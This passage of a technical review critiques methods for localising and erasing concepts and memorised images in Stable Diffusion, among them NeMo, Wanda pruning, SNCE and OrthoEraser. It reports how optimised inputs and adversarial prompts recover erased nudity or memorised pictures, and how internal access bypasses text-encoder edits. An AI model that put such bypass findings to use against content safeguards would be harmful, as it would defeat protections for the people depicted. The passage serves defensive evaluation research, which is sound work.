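That is far more than in FIA, where only 0.65% of the selected weights were in six or more of the ten masks. The layers differ, but contrast prompts probably explain much of the gap. A weight that scores high for every picture doesn't score higher when a prompt mentions a golf ball, so FIA's contrast removes it before counting. Liao and colleagues score each caption alone. Their score also includes the size of the weight, which is the same for every prompt, so the score itself produces some of the overlap. Because they leave the general weights unchanged instead of deleting them, they have no ablation test to confirm that those weights serve all pictures.

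The two ideas would be easy to combine. FIA could compute extra masks for concepts to be kept, including similar ones such as other dogs, and spare the weights that recur in those masks. The rule would then also work when erasing a single concept.

### How many weights, and would they be the same ones?

As with ConceptPrune, the mask sizes don't measure how many weights a concept uses, because they depend on when the picture stops being recognisable. Deng and colleagues recommend starting with about 1% of the weights for an object and raising this to 3% if the object proves difficult to forget. For painters, they used 3% for Van Gogh and 2% for the rest. A larger mask for golf balls than for churches could mean that golf balls occupy more weights, or that the score is worse at finding the weights for golf balls.

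Deng and colleagues also tested how many samples FIA needs by computing the contrast from 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 generated samples per concept. The share of erased objects still recognised was 2.7% with one sample, 2.0% with five and 1.9% with either 10 or 20. For nudity, the number of detected body parts fell from 36 with one sample to 32 with 10 or 20.

Forget-It-All concludes from this that the contrast is highly stable across changes in grammar, context and phrasing. But the trial varied the number of samples, and it measured how well the erasure worked, not how many weights the masks shared. As the example with P, Q, R and S showed, two entirely different selections of weights can remove the same concept. The masks computed from one sample and from 20 might be nearly identical, or they might share a fifth of their weights and both still erase the concept.

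The single-sample result suggests that the margin in the contrast does little for the outcome, though it may make the selection more repeatable. One sample has no spread, so σ_b is either zero or undefined, and the margin can't have filtered out unstable weights as intended. Erasure was still almost as good, and the CLIP score was nearly the same (29.49 against 29.56).

In another set of results, Deng and colleagues give standard deviations for each method, and FIA's are all zero. This is because FIA calculates its mask without training, so the same prompts and starting noise always produce the same mask. The zeros don't measure how results vary when the prompts or noise change.

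FIA also computes all its masks on the intact model, although deleting weights for one concept could change which weights matter for the next. Li, Xiao and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Deng's, had treated this as a serious problem in *Sculpting Memory* (2025). They erase concepts by retraining only the weights that a mask selects. At regular intervals, they drop some weights from the mask and add others whose accumulated gradients are high. The share they replace shrinks to zero by the end of training.

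On the same ten objects, Li and colleagues left 8.4% recognisable, compared with 22.6% for SalUn, which uses a fixed mask. They also used a different training objective, which steers each erased object towards a broader category (a tench becomes some other fish), so the changing mask can't explain the whole difference. But if the relevant weights do shift during unlearning, a mask from the intact model identifies only the weights that were relevant at the start.

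The stability of FIA's weight selection would be easy to measure. Deng and colleagues list 30 places for their object prompts but need only about five per object. Someone could compute one mask for golf balls from half of the places and another from the rest, then repeat this with different starting noise. FIA takes about 11 seconds per concept, so 100 masks would take less than 20 minutes.

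## Memorised images: whether different inputs lead to the same neurons

Classifiers and CLIP scores can only estimate whether a style or an object is gone from a picture. Memorised training images allow a more precise test. Some captions make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce one training image almost pixel for pixel, whatever the starting noise. A researcher who tries to remove that image knows exactly what should no longer appear, so its return is easy to detect.

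Researchers usually count an output as a copy if its similarity to the original is above 0.7, as measured by SSCD, a network built to detect copied images. Studies of this model commonly use the same 500 captions, 112 of which lead it to reproduce the whole picture. The other 388 lead it to reproduce only part, such as the background or one object, and for these the similarity to the whole picture is much less informative. *JaRS* (2026) describes partial copying as far more common, so the score is more informative for whole-picture copying, which is rarer.

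### Finding neurons with unusual activations

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for each memorised image. They defined a neuron as one entry of a value vector in cross-attention, where the prompt enters the image model. They searched seven of the model's 16 cross-attention layers, because silencing the value layer in any of the other nine barely affected copying. Silencing certain key layers reduced copying, but the images then often stopped matching their prompts.

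They excluded convolutional and feed-forward layers because copying continued even when they switched off many neurons there. But in the convolutional examples they show, they had switched off a random half of the neurons, which is weak evidence about the effect of switching off carefully chosen ones. Chavhan and colleagues stopped the same kind of copying by pruning selected feed-forward weights.

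NeMo, their method, begins by looking for neurons that respond unusually to a memorised caption. For each neuron it computes

z = (a − μ) / σ

Here a is the neuron's absolute activation, averaged over the caption's tokens, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over captions the model hasn't memorised. If a neuron averages 0.5 on those captions with a standard deviation of 0.1, and reaches 1.2 for another caption, its z for that caption is 7.

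NeMo silences every neuron with a z above 5 and checks whether the copying has stopped. If it hasn't, NeMo lowers the cut-off by 0.25 and tries again. Each time, it also adds the next most active neuron in each layer, since a neuron that varies a lot between ordinary captions may matter without reaching a high z.

NeMo checks for copying after only the first denoising step, because with a memorised caption the model already starts to turn any starting noise into the same picture at that step. It runs the step from ten random seeds and measures how similar the resulting changes to the noise are. It treats copying as stopped when the similarity falls below 0.428, one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary captions.

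Using a single denoising step matters less here than it would for ConceptPrune, because the values in cross-attention depend only on the prompt. A neuron's z is therefore the same at every step and for every seed. The step and the seeds affect only the check of what happens when neurons are silenced, and Hintersdorf and colleagues used different seeds to evaluate the final results.

### How a single neuron can be enough

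The search selects a median of 26.5 neurons for a fully copied picture. NeMo switches these back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time, and discards any that don't restart the copying. This leaves a median of four neurons. For partly copied pictures, the median falls from 674.5 to 21.

For 28 of the fully copied pictures, only one neuron remained, and Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that single neurons are responsible for memorising them. But the narrowing procedure can leave one neuron even when several are involved. Suppose copying needs two neurons, P and Q, so that silencing either one stops it. NeMo starts with both silenced. It switches P back on, and copying is still blocked, so it discards P. When it switches Q on, copying restarts, so it keeps Q. If it had checked Q first, it would have kept P instead, even though copying depends on both.

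Silencing the neurons NeMo selects works well on the original captions. It lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while silencing the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Halving the selected neurons' activations lowered it to 0.62. After silencing, the pictures still matched their captions about as well as before, and they now varied with the starting noise. For a few captions, mostly ones for which the model copies part of a training image, NeMo selected more than 100 neurons, and silencing them all did not stop the copying.

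The number of neurons selected depends on the threshold for calling a picture copied. When the researchers raised it from 0.428 to 0.498, the median for partly copied pictures dropped from 21 neurons to 7, and when they lowered it to 0.288, the median rose to 32. The similarity scores after silencing hardly changed. As with the masks of ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All, the count is only the size of a set that worked when silenced.

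Some neurons are also linked to more than one picture. Two neurons in the first layer together account for 17% of the fully copied pictures. One is linked to pictures of people and the other to several podcast covers. Two neurons in the third layer recur for pictures of iPhone cases. Each of these neurons seems to relate to a kind of picture, so it is less likely to store a particular one.

To see what else the neurons do, Hintersdorf and colleagues silenced up to 750 of them and generated pictures from ordinary prompts. Average quality barely changed, but the same was true when they silenced random neurons. An average over everyday scenes could also hide a decline in how well the model draws podcast covers.

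NeMo correctly selected no neurons for 442 of 500 captions that the model had not memorised. For the other 58, it selected a median of 62 neurons, far more than for a memorised image, so a long list of neurons can be a false alarm.

### Other inputs bring the picture back

NeMo searches from one caption per picture, so it leaves open whether other inputs could still produce the picture. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all five from NeMo, tested this by giving pruned models inputs that replace the text encoder's output. Such an input is a long list of numbers that need not correspond to any sentence, so only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

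They tested NeMo and the Wanda-based pruning of Chavhan and colleagues, which removed 1% of the weights in the matrices it searched. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each pruned model still copied in at least one of ten attempts:

| Model and method | Original caption | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0 | 72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6 | 100 |
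| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0 | 53 |

The results for version 2.0 come from only 32 pictures, but both methods are clearly much more reliable at stopping the captions from producing the pictures than at removing the pictures from the model.

One objection is that the input itself might contain the picture, since it holds 59,136 numbers and the compressed image that the model works on has only 16,384. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a long enough search for inputs could make the intact model reproduce all of 100 ordinary photographs. A picture's return is therefore evidence that the model stored it only if the search was short. They limited the search to a twentieth of the length that reproduced all the photographs, and at that limit at most 2% of unmemorised pictures appeared.

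Under this limit, the evidence against NeMo is very strong, because even the shortest search tested, a fiftieth of the limit, recovered 73% of the memorised pictures. With Wanda, a search half as long as the limit recovered 49%. A search three times as long as the limit recovered 91%, but it also produced 25% of the unmemorised pictures. Wanda seems to have damaged the route to the memorised pictures more thoroughly, though most of them were still recoverable.

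For partly copied pictures, a separate comparison of the foreground showed that it came back in 35% of cases after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, compared with 7% for unmemorised pictures. The effect is weaker but in the same direction.

Pruning still protects against people who can only type prompts. When Kowalczuk and colleagues used an existing method that searches for text prompts, it recovered none of the memorised images after pruning. This protection matters less once a company has published a model's weights.

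### How far apart the inputs lay

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether the successful inputs resembled one another by making 100 of them for a single picture, each from a different random starting point. All 100 reproduced the picture. On average, they were further apart than the random starting points had been, and the same happened when the searches began from 100 unrelated captions.

Almost every successful input stayed close to its starting point, so the spread comes partly from the researchers' choice to start in different places. More surprisingly, there was a successful input near every starting point they tried.

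They conclude that the triggers have no fixed location among the possible inputs. That seems right, but it doesn't show where the picture is stored in the network, because many different inputs could lead to the same few neurons.

They also compared the activations inside the model at the first denoising step, with the starting noise held fixed. The activations for 100 inputs that produce the same picture differed about as much as those for 100 different memorised pictures. This is almost unavoidable in NeMo's layers, because each value neuron computes a weighted sum of the input's entries, and very different inputs nearly always give different sums. The result is more informative for the feed-forward layers, where the differences were only slightly smaller. But the comparison covers only the first step, when the picture is still mostly noise, so the activations could become more alike later.

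### How much the selections overlapped

In the most direct test of selection stability, Kowalczuk and colleagues reran NeMo and Wanda from each of the 100 inputs. They measured the overlap between the selections in the usual way and averaged it over every pair of inputs.

For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. Two selections of equal size with an overlap of 0.6 share three-quarters of their weights, which is far more than expected by chance and much more than Chen and colleagues found for differently worded facts.

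However, the overlap was about as large between different memorised pictures, so the similarity between selections depends little on the particular picture. It probably arises partly because Wanda tends to select the same large weights repeatedly, as it does in ConceptPrune's masks.

NeMo's overlap was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. These figures make the selection look more stable than it is, because the overlap counted as 1 whenever NeMo selected no neurons in a layer for either input. If that happened for 70 of 100 pairs, and the other 30 pairs had no neurons in common, the layer would still score 0.7. In a separate count over the fully copied pictures, NeMo selected no neurons in three of its seven layers. The first layer is the best guide because NeMo selects most of its neurons there, and there too the overlap was similar for different pictures.

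### Incomplete, not unique, or spread out

If a picture returns after neurons are silenced, that is evidence that the selection of neurons was incomplete, whereas low overlap between two selections is evidence that neither is unique. Suppose a caption produces a picture through neuron A and then neuron B, while an unusual input produces it through C and then D. One researcher silences A and another silences B. Either cut stops the caption from producing the picture, so neither selection is unique. The unusual input still produces the picture after either cut, so both selections are also incomplete.

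Repeatability and completeness are separate properties of a selection. If every search from the caption led to A, the selection would be repeatable but still incomplete. A complete selection need not be unique, since silencing either A and C or B and D would block both routes.

The return of the memorised images shows that the selections of NeMo and Wanda were incomplete, but not that a new search would select different neurons. The overlap measurements show that the selection does change with the input. This doesn't establish that the model uses different weights for each input, because an unreliable score would also produce different selections.

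Kowalczuk and colleagues' third conclusion is that memorisation is not local at all. In the example with A, B, C and D, the selections are incomplete and not unique, yet only four neurons are involved. To show that a picture is spread throughout the model, one would have to show that no small selection is complete.

Two further experiments come closer to this. In one, the researchers applied NeMo repeatedly, each time searching for new inputs that still produced the memorised images and pruning the neurons NeMo selected for those inputs as well. After five rounds, new inputs still brought back 99% of the images, so pruning a few extra neurons in the value layers was evidently not enough to prevent this.

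In the other, they pruned more weights with Wanda. They measured image quality by FID, which compares a large set of generated pictures with real ones. A lower score is better, and the intact model scores 14.4.

| Share of weights pruned in the searched matrices | Pictures brought back by other inputs (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 16.9 |
| 2% | 54 | 18.2 |
| 3% | 32 | 20.4 |
| 5% | 8 | 25.5 |
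| 10% | 1 | 37.3 |

Pruning 10% of the weights removed nearly all the memorised pictures, but it also damaged the model. Pictures made from paraphrases of the memorised captions matched their prompts less well, with the CLIP score falling from 0.37 to 0.33. These layers therefore contain a set of weights whose removal stops nearly all the copying, but the set isn't specific to memorisation. There was no test with a random 10% of the weights, which might have shown that general damage alone prevents exact copying.

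The choice of denoising steps made a smaller difference. With Wanda's weights taken from only the first step, other inputs brought back 79% of the pictures, compared with 73% for the usual ten steps and 59% for all 50. As in ConceptPrune's own trial, using more steps may simply have led to more pruning.

None of this rules out a compact store elsewhere. Both routes in the example could end at the same neuron E, which produces the picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their neurons only trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. Kowalczuk and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be signs of locality in layers they studied less closely, such as self-attention. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that no method has yet found a small selection that removes a memorised picture for every input.

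### Retraining the whole model

As a remedy, Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained all the model's weights. They repeatedly searched for inputs that still produced a memorised picture, then trained the model to produce similar pictures that were not copies from those inputs. They also trained it on ordinary images and captions to preserve quality.

After five passes through the memorised pictures, other inputs brought back only 2% of them, and FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, other inputs brought back 6%. The protection is not complete, because doubling the length of the search brought back 29% of the memorised pictures, compared with 8% of unmemorised ones. Training against inputs from longer searches reduced the 29% to 5%.

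They take the remedy's success as a sign that removal requires changes to the whole model, especially since retraining with small add-on matrices had failed. But unlike pruning, the remedy both changes every weight and trains on many inputs for each picture. The second difference may matter more. After fine-tuning with ESD, which uses a single prompt per concept, other inputs brought back 98% of the pictures. SISS, which retrains the whole image network to forget a particular picture but doesn't use these unusual inputs, left 39% recoverable. Retraining only the weights that Wanda selects, with the same variety of inputs, would separate the two explanations.

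A successful edit is poor evidence of where the information was stored, as Hase and colleagues found with facts. Changing every weight can remove an image that depends on only a few of them.

Researchers have not settled the question since. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) still describes memorisation as typically confined to specific parameters or neurons, particularly in the value layers, and mentions two further methods from 2026 that prune or deactivate them. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) instead attributes memorisation to the text encoder's output, as its title indicates. If so, part of the explanation is outside the network that NeMo and Wanda prune. The same paper recounts an earlier finding that, for memorised images, attention in the last denoising steps concentrates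 on the token that marks the end of the prompt. A search limited to the early steps could miss what happens in these later ones.

### Concept neurons that become active again

Unusual inputs seem to bring back memorised pictures without using the pruned neurons. Work on erased concepts suggests that inputs can also bring back a concept through its original neurons. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* examines models from which ESD had erased nudity, Van Gogh's style or churches. ESD changes weights without setting them to zero, so the neurons remain available.

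To find the neurons related to a concept, the researchers compared each neuron's activation before and after erasure:

ρ = (average activation size in the original model) − (average activation size in the erased model)

A neuron that falls from 8 to 1, for example, scores 7. They selected the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then gave the erased model prompts altered to bring the concept back. The activations of these neurons changed more than those of other neurons at every denoising step they examined. In their example images, neurons whose activation ESD had reduced became active again as the concept reappeared.

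This shows that the neurons' activity correlates with the concept, but not that the neurons cause it to return. If an altered prompt brings back a church through some other mechanism, neurons that respond to churches will become active as soon as the church starts to form. The change in activation tended to grow over the denoising steps, which fits this explanation. The researchers suggest that the effect of the altered prompt may accumulate from step to step.

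They then combined ESD's training objective with pruning, learning a mask that sets about 0.001% of the model's weights to zero. With ordinary prompts, the share of cases in which nudity stayed absent rose from 80% to 95%. With prompts altered by two attacks, it rose from 40% to 86% and from 39% to 82%. The concept neurons' activations also changed less under attack. The gain was less consistent for objects. Under one of the attacks, the share for parachutes fell from 82% to 74%.

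The learned mask doesn't target the concept neurons. Silencing the highest-scoring neuron in every layer instead made nudity harder to bring back, but it raised FID from 14.3 to 17.3, while FID with the learned mask was 13.6. The researchers suggest that these neurons also serve other concepts.

The altered prompts were a milder test than Kowalczuk and colleagues' inputs because they still consisted of ordinary tokens. The two studies also looked at different parts of the network. NeMo's neurons are where the prompt enters, so different inputs can easily activate different ones. The concept neurons are in the layers that process the image, where different inputs that produce the same content are more likely to produce similar activations. To test whether this explains the difference, researchers could measure the overlap in those image-processing layers across many inputs that reproduce the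 same memorised picture, at both early and late denoising steps.

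## Learned features, attention heads and whole modules instead of single neurons

Researchers usually work out what a neuron does by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so the answer can depend on which inputs they collected. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) by running sentences from several text collections through BERT and looking at the ones that activated a given neuron most in each collection. Within one collection, these sentences often had something obvious in common, so the neuron seemed to represent a single concept. But the top sentences for the same neuron in another collection often shared something quite different.

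Suppose a neuron responds to both dates and recipes. It will look like a date neuron in a collection of biographies and a recipe neuron in a collection of cookery pages. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have no reason to suspect the other response. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how narrow common text collections are and partly to the geometry of BERT's representations.

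Here the unit stays the same but its apparent meaning changes with the inputs, whereas in unstable selection new inputs lead to new units. This matters for localisation because researchers often select units with very few prompts, such as the 20 pairs that Chavhan and colleagues used for Van Gogh. Choosing another kind of unit isn't enough to avoid the problem, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion in directions that combine many neurons, and learned features are such directions.

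### Training a sparse autoencoder

If a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, no search over neurons can separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to find the directions. It takes the activations x from one place in the model, turns them into a longer list z in which only a few entries differ from zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

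z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. If feature 7 has the value 3, the autoencoder adds three times column 7 to the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · ‖e − ê‖²

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. If x is (3, 1) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (3, 0), this term is 1. In the second term, e is the part of x that the autoencoder missed, and ê is an attempt to rebuild that part using only features that have been inactive for a long time. Without this term, many features would never become active. The constant α is small, such as 1/32.

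The loss used to learn features rewards reconstructing the activations from a few features, and has no term for concepts. Researchers hope that the features will match concepts people have names for, but they still have to look at the inputs that activate a feature to find out what it means. The illusion in BERT arose at this step.

### Features at the first, middle and last denoising steps

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For 200,000 prompts, they recorded what three cross-attention blocks added to the internal representation at each image position. Each autoencoder turned the 1,280 numbers recorded at a position into 5,120 features, of which 10 or 20 could be active at once. Because the activations change so much during generation, they trained separate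 autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps.

To label the features, they generated 40,000 more pictures and used other networks to detect and outline the objects in them. A feature got an object's name if the area where it was active and the area inside the object's outline had an overlap score above 0.5. The score is the usual overlap measure, applied to areas of a picture instead of sets of units. Using a large, varied set of pictures makes an illusion like the one in BERT less likely, but a feature can only be named after an object that the networks can detect.

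The researchers then used the named features to predict where each object in a new prompt would end up. After a single pass over pure noise, the predicted outlines in the middle block already had an overlap score of about 0.26 with the real ones. Two areas of equal size with that score share about 41% of their surface. Always guessing the centre would also produce some overlap, so the features don't account for all of the 0.26. The result is still surprising, because the model's own estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable at that point. By the middle step, the predictions had almost stopped improving.

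The features also became more specific. The average similarity in meaning between names attached to the same feature rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.664 at the last, while the average similarity between different features fell from 0.433 to 0.344. At the last step, the predicted outline of one church left out its doors and windows, which presumably had their own features by then.

None of this measures whether the same features recur over time. Tinaz and colleagues trained each autoencoder separately, so feature 524 at the middle step has no fixed counterpart at the first step. When they needed a counterpart, they chose the feature whose names were closest in meaning.

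They also changed the features to see how the image would change. To move an object, they added its feature directions in one quarter of the image and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single direction, for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes, across the whole image. They made these changes during the first 20 or so steps, the next 20, or the last 10.

| When they intervened | Object in the chosen quarter (%) | Style edits that succeeded (%) | Average gain in similarity to the style | Difference from the original picture |
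|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 69 | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35 | 93 | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23 | 78 | 0.006 | 0.114 |

An object would land in the chosen quarter 25% of the time by chance, so only the early intervention clearly worked. For styles, intervening in the middle steps worked best. Early style edits changed the picture a lot without giving it the style, and final ones changed little except texture. The success rates for styles overstate the effect, because any rise in CLIP similarity counted as a success and a random change would raise it about half the time. The average gain is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle steps as in the early or final ones.

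The early object edits were ten times as strong as the middle-stage ones, so the comparison isn't quite even. But the example pictures suggest that the middle-stage edits failed to move the main object mainly because the layout was already fixed, not because they were weaker. Those edits still affected the image, distorting it and in one case turning a teacup in the target quarter into a book.

ConceptPrune's success doesn't show when a style forms, so it needn't conflict with these results, even though Chavhan and colleagues hold that styles form early. The weights it removes are also missing in the middle steps, when style edits work best. The same weights could respond to the painter's name at step 3 and shape the brushwork at step 25.

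The autoencoders also leave out much of what the blocks do. Those trained on activations from prompted runs accounted for 37% to 65% of the variation in those activations, so deleting every feature labelled with a concept could leave part of the concept in the variation the autoencoders don't capture. Several features also often respond to the same area, such as the food in a bowl, so one may make up for the loss of another.

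SAeUron, an erasure method by Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja, trains a single autoencoder on the activations from all time steps, as Tinaz and colleagues note. A feature therefore has the same direction at steps 5 and 40, so a researcher can check directly whether the same features respond to a concept at both. He, Weng and colleagues (2025) write in *A Single Neuron Works* that SAeUron selects features using average activation as the threshold, which they consider too imprecise.

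A threshold of this kind only works if the average is typical of the step. Suppose a feature averages 4 in the first half of the process and 1 in the second, so its overall average is 2.5. An activation of 2 at a late step is twice the average for that half but below the overall average. A separate threshold for each step would catch this activation, which a single threshold would miss.

### Different concepts still share features

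Sparse autoencoders reduce, but do not eliminate, the sharing of units between concepts. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared the language model Gemma-2-2B with two autoencoders trained on it, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For each concept, such as a part of speech or a news topic, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then calculated the usual overlap, but for all the sets at once.

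For four parts of speech, this overlap was around 38% among the model's own neurons and around 18% among the features of the smaller autoencoder. The larger autoencoder had less overlap than the smaller one on all five datasets. Ranking by average activation tends to select units that are active all the time, as Dai and colleagues saw in BERT, so the overlap might have been lower for both neurons and features with a different score.

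A unit that responds to two concepts can still be used to tell them apart if it responds more strongly to one. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full range of each unit's activations for different concepts. Their separability score is 0 if a unit responds identically to every concept and 1 if its activations for different concepts never overlap. For 14 categories of encyclopaedia entry, the average was 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.680 for the larger one. Part of this gain may come from how they scored rarely active features. They gave a unit a score of 1 whenever all its activations belonged to one concept, which can happen by chance if the unit is active only once or twice. Large autoencoders are likely to have more such features.

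Their remedy is to weaken a unit only as far as its activation points to the target concept. For an activation x, they estimate the probability π that it came from the target and not from one of the other concepts, treating all concepts as equally likely beforehand. They then replace x with

(1 − π) · x

Suppose an activation of 4 is three times as common for the target as for all the other concepts together. Then π is 0.75, and the method reduces the activation to 1. It does not change activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's mean, because the estimate is unreliable there.

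To compare units, the researchers measured how much the model's accuracy fell on the target concept and subtracted the average fall on the other concepts. With their partial method, features did better than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the selected units to zero instead, features did better in only 19 of 40, which is no better than chance.

So the advantage of features depends on how researchers remove them. Full ablation discards the information in the activation's strength, which is where features seem to separate concepts best. This may also help explain why autoencoder features did no better than neurons in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, although that test swapped values between runs rather than setting them to zero.

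### What "a single neuron" means in SNCE

The "neuron" that *A Single Neuron Works* links to a concept such as nudity is a sparse autoencoder feature, one of 3,072 that He and colleagues trained on the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. That layer represents each token by 768 numbers, which are its neurons in the ordinary sense. A feature's direction can involve all of them, so removing one feature can change all 768.

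Their method, SNCE, uses 100 contrast pairs to select features, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". For each feature, He and colleagues multiply the number of tokens at which it is active by its average activation. They discard any feature that is active at all in the plain prompts and rank the rest by this score. This is much stricter than ConceptPrune's contrast, which accepts a weight if its score rises by any amount. However, it would discard a feature central to the concept if that feature responded even weakly to a single token in one plain prompt.

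Removing the top feature reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 646 to 25. Removing the top 10 reduced it to 23, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 17, so most of the effect comes from one feature. The CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 31.34 to 30.97 with one feature removed and to 30.87 with 20 removed.

The test prompts came from a collection that He and colleagues had also used to train the autoencoder, and the rest of the training text was other prompts likely to produce unsafe images. The features may therefore suit this kind of text unusually well. A feature that seems to represent only nudity here could also respond to something that rarely appears in such prompts, just as a BERT neuron's apparent meaning depended on the text collection.

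### Acting before the denoiser

SNCE avoids the time-step problem by acting on the text encoder, which processes the prompt once, before the first denoising step. The image model receives the same result at every step, so the selected features can't differ between step 5 and step 40, and the starting noise can't affect them. He et al. give this independence from the randomness of diffusion as one reason for working on the text encoder.

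However, this search reveals nothing about the image model. It can identify the direction in which the text encoder represents a request for nudity, but the weights used to generate naked bodies remain unchanged. Anyone who can feed the image model a different input would therefore bypass the edit entirely. Kowalczuk and colleagues used this kind of access to recover memorised pictures, by replacing the text encoder's output. Text prompts alone can also bypass the edit to some extent. On one set of prompts designed to defeat such defences, the model produced nudity in 42.6% of cases with SNCE and 98.7% without it.

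The selected feature could also change with the prompts. Acting early removes the variation between steps and seeds, but a researcher would still have to repeat the search with another 100 pairs to see whether the same feature ranked first.

### Coupled features

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, argue that removing a harmful feature also disturbs harmless ones because their directions overlap. To find the affected features, they subtract the harmful features from the activations, run the autoencoder's encoder again on what is left, and measure how much every other feature changes. They treat the features that change most as coupled to the harmful ones.

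Suppose a harmful feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and a harmless one has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 1. The activations are then 2 · (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). If the encoder reads a feature by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products, its reading for the harmless feature is 2.6 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 2.2. Removing the harmful feature leaves activations of (0.6, 0.8) and lowers this reading by 1.2, to 1, so the two features are coupled.

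OrthoEraser prevents this fall by subtracting only the part of the harmful direction that is at right angles to the coupled ones:

d* = (I − P) · d

Here d is the combined contribution of the harmful features, and P projects onto the space of the coupled directions. In the example, d is (2, 0) and d* is (1.28, −0.96). Subtracting d* leaves (1.32, 1.76). The harmless feature's reading stays at 2.2, but the harmful feature's reading is 1.32, compared with 0.6 after direct removal, so the protected version removes less of the harmful feature. Subtracting d* twice lowers the harmful reading to 0.04. This may be why Shi and colleagues had to subtract three times d* before the harmful content disappeared reliably.

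The example also shows that coupling may not measure damage to harmless content. The harmless feature had a true strength of 1, and direct removal left it at exactly 1. The other 1.2 in its reading was interference from the harmful feature. A large change in a reading therefore shows only that two directions overlap. The change could still matter if later layers have come to rely on the higher reading. A trained encoder can correct for some of the overlap.

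Shi and colleagues tested their method on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here takes the intact model's pictures as the reference, so a low value means that little has changed:

| Features suppressed | Body parts detected | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| Harmful features, directly | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| Coupled features only | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
| Harmful features, with coupled directions protected | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

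Suppressing the coupled features barely reduced nudity and damaged ordinary pictures the most, so these features seem to serve general content. Silencing an equally large random set of features in place of the harmful set lowered the nudity count only to 598, and amplifying the harmful features raised it to 691. Together, these checks are good evidence that the harmful features contribute to nudity in particular.

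In the last row, the drop in FID from 16.64 to 1.15 may not be due only to protecting the coupled directions. All three numbers in the row for direct suppression are identical to those for SNCE with 20 features, so that row appears to come from SNCE and not from OrthoEraser with the protection switched off. The two methods also differ in other ways. SNCE edits layer 9, while OrthoEraser edits layer 10, and switching to layer 9 was enough to raise OrthoEraser's count from 5 to 17.

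SNCE and OrthoEraser also differ in what they subtract. In He and colleagues' formula, SNCE subtracts the activations for a fixed list of words, such as "naked" and "nude", from every prompt. OrthoEraser subtracts the harmful features only as far as they are active in the current prompt. For a prompt such as "a bowl of fruit", those features should be inactive, so OrthoEraser would change almost nothing, while SNCE would still make its full edit. This difference alone could account for most of the gap in FID on ordinary prompts.

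Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the protection also gets harder to maintain as the list of concepts grows. Each coupled feature rules out one more direction for the edit, so protecting 768 independent directions in a 768-dimensional space would leave nothing to subtract.

### Attention heads over 50 steps

A coarser unit might be more stable because it averages over many neurons. One such unit is the attention head, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 in its cross-attention layers. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how relevant each head is to 34 broad concepts, such as animals, colours and materials.

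They generated 2,100 images and examined every head at each of 50 steps. For each of 34 concepts, they picked a word at random from a list of ten, such as "white" for colour. They compared the keys for these words with the head's queries from the partly generated image, and averaged the attention over all image positions. The concept whose word received the most attention got one point for that head. A concept's points for all 128 heads, scaled to add up to 128, form its relevance vector.

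To test the vectors, Park and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the words of a prompt by −2, one head after another. The copper in a picture had disappeared after 11 heads when they started with those most relevant to materials, but it stayed visible until they reached 71 when they started with the least relevant. In the larger Stable Diffusion XL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa vanished after 211 heads with the most relevant first and stayed visible until 711 with the least relevant first. CLIP scores for several concepts, based on 30 to 150 images per data point, showed the same difference between the two orders.

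The ranking evidently carries information about the concepts. But multiplying by −2 is stronger than ablation, because it reverses a head's contribution and doubles it. Copper might have remained if the researchers had only ablated the 11 heads. The test also provides little evidence about specificity, since the heads for materials may be needed for other things too.

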